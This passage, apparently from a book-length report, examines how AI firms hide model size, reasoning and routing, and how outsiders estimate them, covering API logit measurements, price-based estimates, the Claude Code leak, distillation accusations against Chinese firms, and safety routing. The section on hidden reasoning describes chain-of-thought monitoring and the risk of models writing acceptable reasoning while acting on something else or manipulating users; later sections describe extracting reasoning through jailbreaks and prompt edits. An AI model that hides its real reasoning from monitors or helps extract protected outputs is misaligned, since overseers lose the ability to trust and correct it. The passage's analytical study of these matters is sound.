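Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request. They published the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had retired those models and disclosure could do no harm. This distinction makes sense if the widths are a commercial secret, but it is harder to explain as a safety measure, since the researchers saw no immediate practical consequence of learning even the entire final layer.

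Width alone does not determine a model's parameter count, which also depends on the number of layers. Ada's width of 1,024 matches that of the GPT-2 version with 355 million parameters, but a network with the same width and twice as many layers would have nearly twice as many parameters.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently developed much the same method. For under $1,000, they collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the measured figure. They then guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, as most known models of that width do, and noted that the total could be much higher if the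 model was a mixture of experts.

The measurement is sound, but the step down to 4,096 is weak because OpenAI has often used other widths, including 12,288 for GPT-3 and the 1,536 it confirmed for babbage-002. The estimate of 7 billion parameters is weaker still, since it depends on that step.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block this kind of measurement or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, for example, refusing requests that combined two of the features they had used. Such limits also affect ordinary customers who use one of those features to keep unwanted words out of a model's answers. Finlayson and colleagues thought the providers should not change the APIs, because knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

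### Size from price and speed

Providers can restrict the scores they return, but they can't hide what they charge or how fast a model writes. The chips have to read every active parameter from memory to write a token. If a group of chips can read 20 trillion bytes a second and each parameter takes up one byte, a model with 200 billion active parameters can write at most 100 tokens a second for one user, leaving aside techniques that produce several tokens per reading. One reading can serve many users at once, which lowers the cost per token but slows each user's answer. Outsiders can therefore estimate a model's size better from speed and price together than from either alone.

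Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated the size of GPT-4o from its speed and price. GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second, and OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o seemed to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters, though he warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

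To make the estimate, Erdil had to guess how far OpenAI's prices exceeded its costs, and he treated GPT-4o as a smaller copy of GPT-4 with the same proportions. He also took GPT-4's size to be 1.8 trillion parameters, without qualification, so any error in the 2023 leak may carry over into his estimate.

Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters, largely because he assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens. Erdil calculated that a very well-optimised setup might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money, so a reader who assumed a thin margin could defend a figure several times higher.

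Response times can also give clues about a model's type of architecture. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how long models took to begin answering as prompts grew longer. For two GPT-5.6 models the delay curved upwards, which is consistent with attention whose computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. The delay followed a very different pattern for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. OpenAI charges double for input once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges a flat rate. These prices fit the timing results, but firms can set prices for many other reasons.

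### Size from what a model knows

Two studies from 2026 start from the idea that a network can only store so much per parameter, without considering hardware or profit margins. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but it has to memorise the year an obscure museum opened.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Li then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The estimates in the revised version of the paper are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The 90% ranges are very wide, with GPT-5.5's running from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

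The slope of that line makes the method fragile, because five extra percentage points double the estimated size. Refusals can lower the estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, far below the older Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to the newer model refusing more questions.

The first version of Li's paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, two researchers reran Li's code and found two problems. Contrary to the paper's description, the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised the scores of small models and inflated the size estimates for large ones. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which the two researchers did not trust either. Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in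 about four days and that the method could not yet size closed models reliably.

By then the first figure had already spread. Alan D. Thompson, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, listed it as a useful cross-reference for them. The Memo's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) estimates that the model has about 5 trillion parameters, based on its price, the supply of chips and the number of users.

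Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated only a minimum size for each model. He gave models fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and counted how often they supplied the right next word. Almost every model has seen these texts in training, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the estimated minimum was between 11% and 86% of the true size. The minimum for GPT-5.4 was 111 billion parameters, so the model could have 1 trillion.

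One company has given a figure that can be used to check Li's estimates. Elon Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Li's revised estimate for Grok 4 is 2 trillion, with a range from 619 billion to 6.3 trillion. Musk's figure falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence for the estimate's accuracy.

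| Model | Nikolić, minimum | Li, first version | Li, revised | Other figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 720 billion | – | Erdil: 200 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | The Memo: 5 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*: 1.5 trillion |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 2 trillion | Musk: 3 trillion |

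Excluding the minimums, the estimates for GPT-4o differ from one another by a factor of more than three, as do those for Opus 4.6. The three estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of more than six, even though they all come from versions of the same test.

Li's questions may be better at showing which models are related. Separately trained models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update to Opus 4. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 rarely gave the same wrong answer, so OpenAI may have retrained the model or changed it substantially between the two versions, but the samples are small.

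### The Claude Code source leak

Claude Code is a program that lets software developers give Claude tasks from a command line. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code. Companies usually scramble such code before release, but *Inside Claude Code* explains that version 2.1.88 came with a source map, a file that can be used to unscramble it. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, found the file on 31 March and posted a link on X, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub.

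The leak contained about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the exposed parts included the agent architecture, tool integrations and execution logic. Users had previously extracted system prompts from chatbots, but this leak let competitors read the working code that turns a model into a coding agent. It also revealed unreleased features, including two called Kairos and autoDream.

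The leak did not expose the design of Claude itself. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to models on remote servers, so the program does not need to contain the weights, the number of parameters or the training data. Anthropic said in a statement printed by TechSpot (2026) that the release included no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company blamed human error in packaging and denied that there was a security breach.

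The leak gave rivals the names and structure that scrambling removes from a program, and saved them the work of studying the scrambled copy already on every customer's computer. VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property", which may overstate Anthropic's loss, because a determined rival could have studied that copy anyway.

Anthropic had accidentally exposed material before the source code leak. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) mentions a similar exposure in 2025. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) reports that days before the leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a model called Mythos.

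### What secrecy protected, and from whom

If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, the outline of GPT-4's design stayed secret for less than four months. Well-funded rivals were best placed to use the information that a mixture of 16 experts worked at 1.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis argued that OpenAI hid the architecture because others could replicate it, not because it posed an existential risk. That fits Sutskever's statement that competition was the main reason for withholding details.

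Rival firms probably need such leaks less than anyone else. They know what their own models cost to run, so they can infer more from a competitor's price and speed than Erdil could. Engineers also move between firms. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo with OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI then asked them not to publish it.

Firms were more successful at keeping secret what a rival would need to build the same model. None of these leaks and measurements revealed a full set of weights, the training data or a complete training recipe. Keeping these secret has some value for safety as well as for business. Hiding the parameter count adds little to that protection, and it does not prevent distillation, since a firm can train a model on a competitor's answers without knowing how the competitor's model works.

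Customers and independent researchers have only estimates that differ severalfold. Nikolić points out that they cannot tell whether one model beats another because it uses better methods or because it is larger. They also can't check what a model costs to run. Providers have another commercial reason to hide a model's size, because a customer who knew the cost could see the markup.

The API restrictions of 2024 also made it harder for customers to detect model updates that a provider hadn't announced. Finlayson and colleagues had shown that customers could tell from the pattern in a model's scores whether the provider had retrained the model or only changed something smaller, such as a hidden prompt.

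## Hidden reasoning, open-weight rivals and copying, 2024 to 2026

The API limits of early 2024 restricted the scores that came with a model's answers. In September, OpenAI also began to withhold some of the text. Its o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that can run to thousands of words, but users saw only a summary written by a model.

The reasoning made the model much better at mathematics. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American school students, and o1 solved 74%. The post's charts show that accuracy rose as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as the model worked longer on each problem. Like the charts in the GPT-4 report, they give no absolute figures for that compute.

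### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

OpenAI named three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

OpenAI explained only the monitoring argument at length. A developer that can read a model's reasoning may notice, for example, that the model is working out how to manipulate the user. Monitoring works only if the model writes its reasoning freely. If OpenAI rewarded reasoning that sounded polite and followed its policies, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning and act on something else. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the chain of thought to follow policy or please users. Reasoning without this training can contain things a company would not want its product to tell people, so OpenAI decided not to display it.

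This is a good argument for leaving the reasoning unedited but a weaker one for hiding it from everyone. Hiding the text does help keep it unedited, because every embarrassing passage that users saw would add to the pressure to clean it up. But OpenAI can monitor the reasoning whether or not customers also read it, and a programmer could agree to see the raw text at their own risk. OpenAI also printed several of o1-preview's chains of thought in the announcement, though a competitor would need millions of samples, not a few chosen ones, to train a model.

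In January 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that showing the whole chain of thought would lead to "competitive distillation". He added that power users wanted to see it and that OpenAI would look for a balance. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that OpenAI billed programmers for reasoning tokens they could not read.

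### How reasoning becomes training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or 5. If it shows its reasoning as well as the answer, 46, a rival gets a method instead of a single fact: 33 numbers are divisible by 3, 19 by 5 and 6 by both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6.

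The rival first collects a great many questions, preferably ones with answers it can check. It sends them to the teacher, stores each question with the reasoning and the answer, and throws away the examples that came out wrong. It then trains the student to reproduce the teacher's text one token at a time, by reducing

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's reasoning and answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the tokens before it. A chain of thought may supply thousands of tokens to learn from, each showing the student what to do next, while a bare answer supplies only one or two.

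Distillation once had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the original 2015 technique trained a student model to match a teacher model's whole probability distribution. API customers mostly get text, so the newsletter says today's practice is better described as training on synthetic data.

In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that a small model did much better by copying a stronger model's reasoning than by learning to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME, a mathematics exam. The same Alibaba model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

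Hiding a model's chain of thought keeps the best training material from copiers, but not all of it. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. It also reported that a rival used Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which supplies a training signal without any reasoning text.

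### What DeepSeek published

While OpenAI was hiding more, DeepSeek was publishing both weights and designs. Its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, came out in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Readers could again do the calculation that the GPT-4 report had made impossible:

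6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about ten times GPT-3's training compute. It is roughly a seventh of GPT-4's, if SemiAnalysis was right that GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters per token, including those outside the experts.

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.66 million of those hours. Dividing the number of operations in that run by its chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is believable, so the reported cost is consistent with the published size of the model. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, but people often left this out when they repeated the number.

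The R1 paper described the training method in enough detail for others to try it. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. Simple rules score them, mainly on whether the final result is correct. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is about +1.7 and each of the others' is about −0.6. A first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from these scores alone. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start and further rounds of training afterwards. DeepSeek's app displayed R1's full reasoning, and the model's licence allowed anyone to train other models on that reasoning.

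DeepSeek did not publish its training data or training code, and it described the sources of V3's text only in general terms. Outsiders could run R1 and study its design but could not find out what text it was trained on.

The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, after peer review, filled some of the gaps in the first version. It gave more detail about the training data and safety tests, and put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3 itself. In response to the suspicion that it had copied OpenAI, DeepSeek wrote that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such text. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports the same position. DeepSeek's statement does not rule out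 accidental copying, and nobody can test it without the data.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese firm, published a larger model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) lists 69 layers of linear attention (whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text) interleaved with 24 layers of MLA, another kind of attention. DeepSeek had introduced MLA in a paper two years earlier. Competitors do use what a firm publishes, as OpenAI feared in 2023, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued to publish.

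### OpenAI and Google in 2025

OpenAI's summaries revealed little compared with R1. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release, OpenAI began to show more detailed versions of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, by contrast, had displayed its reasoning since December 2024, but in May 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. Programmers complained on Google's developer forum that they had relied on the raw text to find out why a prompt had failed.

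OpenAI also returned to open weights on 5 August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. The model card for the larger one gives 116.8 billion parameters with 5.1 billion active, 36 layers, a width of 2,880, and 128 experts per layer, of which four process each token. It also gives the training time, 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. The system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, doesn't give the parameter count, number of layers or training compute.

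The gpt-oss card disclosed little that people could not learn by downloading the model, since its architecture can be read from the files. The card was vaguer about things the weights do not reveal, describing the training data as "trillions of tokens" without naming the sources. Even so, OpenAI evidently did not consider it dangerous for the public to know how one of its recent models was built. It could make a strong commercial argument that the design of GPT-5, its best model, is a different matter from that of the weaker gpt-oss, but it has not explained how knowing the number of layers or experts in GPT-5 would help somebody do harm.

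The gpt-oss models also write out their full chain of thought. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on it, so that others could monitor it, and advised developers not to show it to users unfiltered. This follows the argument OpenAI made for o1, but lets developers decide whether users see the chain of thought.

### The accusations of copying

After R1 appeared, OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation and opened an inquiry with Microsoft, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. It declined to describe its evidence when Fortune (2025) asked. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, alleging that the copying had continued for another year.

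Google published its own account the same day in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but named none of them. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to the same committee and listed Google among the firms that had accused Chinese companies.

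Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused three firms of copying, and in June it accused Alibaba in a letter to US senators seen by Reuters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the list to seven firms.

| Accused firm | Date of accusation | Exchanges alleged | Fake accounts alleged | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three firms | – |
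| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | as above | – |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | as above | – |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak | May to July |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 12.1 million | – | 14 days in July |
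| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September 2026 | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |

Most of these totals are far above the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its own student models. The comparison is rough, because a single coding task can involve dozens of exchanges and some of the traffic had other purposes. Much of Zhipu's, for instance, was used to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

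Anthropic identified who was behind the campaigns from network addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders can't inspect these records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the claims are specific enough that a wrongly accused firm could contest them in detail.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days. If this is true, people who had chosen a model with a published design were unknowingly using one whose design is secret.

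The US government endorsed the general accusation in a joint advisory of September 2026, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

The advisory also has problems. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 is one of them, although OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. Several others, including Claude 3.7, also came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. The advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had given it away under a licence that allows distillation. These errors suggest that the agencies did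 not check the list closely, but they don't refute the main charge.

In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert (2026) objects that the phrase "distillation attack" confuses a training method that every laboratory uses with the abuse of access through false identities and jailbreaks. He argues that this confusion is driving legislation in Congress.

### The replies

DeepSeek's denial concerns OpenAI's data and V3. Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to reporters. The Next Web found no public rebuttal of the September details by any of the six firms (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

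In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce answered for the companies, calling the charges baseless. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, implying that this left too little time for copying. That inference is weak, given Anthropic's report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

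The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. At least one has done something close to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Because Kimi K2.5 has open weights, Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. The cases differ in whether the developer gave permission, which is a matter of contract. The Next Web noted that distillation is "not obviously illegal", and that American laboratories themselves face lawsuits over training material they did not license.

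### Limits on access

The accused firms could reach Claude only indirectly, because Anthropic does not sell access in China. Anthropic has since added classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning, and it can require the owner of a suspicious account to prove their identity. Programmers now receive a summary of Claude's reasoning and a coded reference to the original. Since Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts, including those of honest developers, also cannot edit the system prompt or messages that precede the reasoning in a conversation, because attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

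Some defences against distillation alter the model's answers. Google mentions real-time measures that "can degrade student model performance", and the American agencies advise firms to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. This works only if the suspect does not notice. A university laboratory that sends thousands of similar questions might be mistaken for a distiller and publish results based on deliberately worsened answers. Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development work raised the same worry in June 2026.

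The US government has considered heavier measures. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, in posts that PC Watch reproduced. In its September report, Anthropic said that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to its Opus models, but gave no figure for Fable.

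### Is copying a safety problem?

Anthropic argues that distillation spreads a model's abilities without its safeguards. Claude's filters run on Anthropic's servers, so a model trained on Claude's answers has no such filters unless its maker builds them. Anthropic also says its own research found that distilled models improved at dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the exchanges used to train them contained little about those subjects. It considers the danger greater if the new model's maker publishes its weights.

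A model copied from Claude does lack Claude's filters, but so would one that Alibaba trained without Claude's help. Copying adds to the danger by letting a firm reach a given level of ability sooner, or reach one it could not otherwise afford. The second is a serious possibility, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

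How much copying speeds up development is disputed, and Anthropic published no numbers with its research finding. Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, but a British government test found its cyber abilities far behind theirs, and its mathematics also lagged. The Decoder took these gaps as a possible sign of distillation. If K3 was distilled, the copy was weakest in cyber, one of the areas that worry Anthropic most. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3's results challenge the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. K3's new architecture partly supports him, because distillation relies on another model's answers, which do not reveal how that model is built.

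The commercial stakes are easier to measure. A million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute to how well Anthropic can defend its lead as it prepares to sell shares. In its letter on Alibaba, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic warned both of advanced cyber capabilities and of American research becoming a "massive subsidy" for competitors.

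Anthropic's account of Zhipu is the best evidence that the safety concern is partly justified. In that account, Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's answers to hacking exercises, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models it considered less protected. Filters protected Fable, and secrecy about its size played no part. The risk of copying is a fair reason to hide raw reasoning and police accounts, but not to withhold parameter counts.

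Even hiding a model's reasoning protects a firm less than it did in 2024. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers and may be easier to learn from. A closed firm's secrecy therefore protects only the abilities that the best open model lacks.

### Meta's change, and what users see now

Meta used to be the main American publisher of open weights. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 described a model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. These figures agree with the rule used above. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that year that openness did Meta little harm because its business was not selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it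 released openly.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its closed Muse models, without disclosing its parameter count or how many tokens it was trained on. Meta said it could match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute, the same kind of relative figure Google had given for PaLM 2. Zuckerberg's safety concern is a reason to keep the weights private, but it does not explain why Meta also stopped publishing the model's size, which it had given for Maverick a year earlier.

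OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all show summaries of their closed models' reasoning. Anthropic was the last to do so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed its raw reasoning in February 2025, and Anthropic began summarising longer passages with Claude 4 that May. DeepSeek still lets users read the full text, and anyone who runs its open weights can see every token the model writes. A summary may leave out a mistake or a doubt, and readers cannot compare it with the original. No display policy can reveal reasoning that a model never puts into words, and the later dispute over GPT-6 Astra centred on that possibility.

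## Routers, parallel runs and system prompts, 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT subscribers could choose among models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. On 7 August OpenAI replaced them with a single default, GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) calls GPT-5 "a unified system", but the system card of the same date lists five models under the name, so users could not tell from the name which model had answered them. The five are a fast model called gpt-5-main, a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, "mini" versions of both, and an even smaller "nano" reasoning model for programmers. A sixth label, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to the reasoning model with parallel runs switched on.

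### GPT-5's router

OpenAI disclosed which cues the router uses and that it keeps training the router on live data, including when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often answers are correct. The router's choices can therefore change even when the models and their names stay the same.

OpenAI did not disclose what kind of program the router is, how many requests it sends to each model or how often it chooses badly. It also did not say whether cost affects the router's choice, although a reasoning model costs more to run because it writes much more text.

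Safety is one possible reason for hiding the router's rules. Someone who knew them could try to word a request so that it reached the fast model, gpt-5-main. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. But OpenAI soon let users pick the fast model themselves, so hiding the rules gave very little protection.

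OpenAI added that choice after a troubled launch. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had fixed faulty routing and raised usage limits to win back users. Jiaxuan You of the University of Illinois, whose laboratory studies routers, told the magazine he believed GPT-5's router sometimes split one query between models and produced subtle contradictions, but he could not confirm it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, pointed out that users who don't know which model answered can't tell whether the router chose the wrong one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and let users see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. Naming the model revealed nothing to competitors about how it worked, so OpenAI could have done it at launch.

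Free users had the router for four months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to reasoning models. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) adds that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and that daily use of ChatGPT had suffered because people preferred quick answers. Going by these figures, free users rarely reached the reasoning model, which the launch documents had presented as half of GPT-5.

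### Moving sensitive chats to another model

In September 2025, paying users complained that ChatGPT was answering some messages with a model they had not chosen. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many Reddit threads about chats that switched models when the subject became emotional or legally sensitive.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" that could move sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had earlier described the feature as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than sensitive or emotional messages.

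This system responds to the subject of the message, as a fallback does, but like a router it may switch to a stronger model than the one the user picked. OpenAI had a plausible reason to switch models, since a model that reasons first may handle a crisis better. It had less reason to make the switch hard to notice. A visible label might upset someone in distress, though Turley did not give that reason. People trying to avoid the system would have learned no more from a label than they could by asking.

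### How much parallel runs help

GPT-5 Pro uses what OpenAI calls "parallel test-time compute". The benefit of running a model several times depends on how the product combines the attempts.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the product takes a majority vote of five attempts. The vote is right if three, four or five attempts are right. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this is

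10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which attempts are right. Five attempts raise accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and 25 would raise it to about 85%.

Real attempts are not independent in this way, because they come from the same parameters. An error learned in training is likely to appear in most of them. Suppose half the questions are easy, and each attempt is right 90% of the time, while the other half trigger such an error, and each attempt is right only 30% of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 60%. A vote of five raises accuracy on the easy questions to 99% but lowers it to 16% on the others, because the majority is usually wrong. Overall accuracy is about 58%, slightly worse than a single attempt, which takes a fifth of the computation.

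Instead of taking a vote among the attempts, a system can use a program to check each answer, which is often possible with computer code. One correct attempt is then enough. With five independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A reader who knows only that a product uses parallel runs therefore can't tell whether to expect a large gain or none.

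OpenAI reported that outside experts preferred GPT-5 Pro's answers to those of gpt-5-thinking 67.8% of the time on more than 1,000 prompts, and that GPT-5 Pro made 22% fewer major errors. It did not disclose how many attempts GPT-5 Pro makes or how it chooses among them. Anthropic was more specific about some of its test results. When it released the Claude 4 models in May 2025, it explained that it got their "high compute" coding scores by sampling several attempts, discarding those that broke existing tests and having a scoring model pick from the rest. The explanation covered how Anthropic ran the benchmark, not how Claude's app works.

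### Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy

Google and xAI sold similar modes in the same summer. xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 at $300 a month. Musk said at the launch that several agents work on a problem separately and then compare notes, like a study group. He said it was not a simple majority vote, because often only one agent finds the trick. By the arithmetic above, a group that recognises the one good answer gets closer to 99% than to 68%.

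Google released Deep Think to subscribers of its $250-a-month plan on 1 August. It said the mode generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. It also said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques to encourage the model to use longer lines of reasoning. Deep Think therefore involved changes to the model as well as extra software around it. xAI did not disclose whether it had trained Grok 4 Heavy in a similar way.

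Neither Google's launch post for Deep Think nor xAI's for Grok 4 Heavy gave the number of parallel runs. The companies differed more in their safety documents. Google published a separate model card for Deep Think and warned in it that the model might be approaching a dangerous level of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI released Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy without a system card and did not publish one for Grok 4 until August.

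### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

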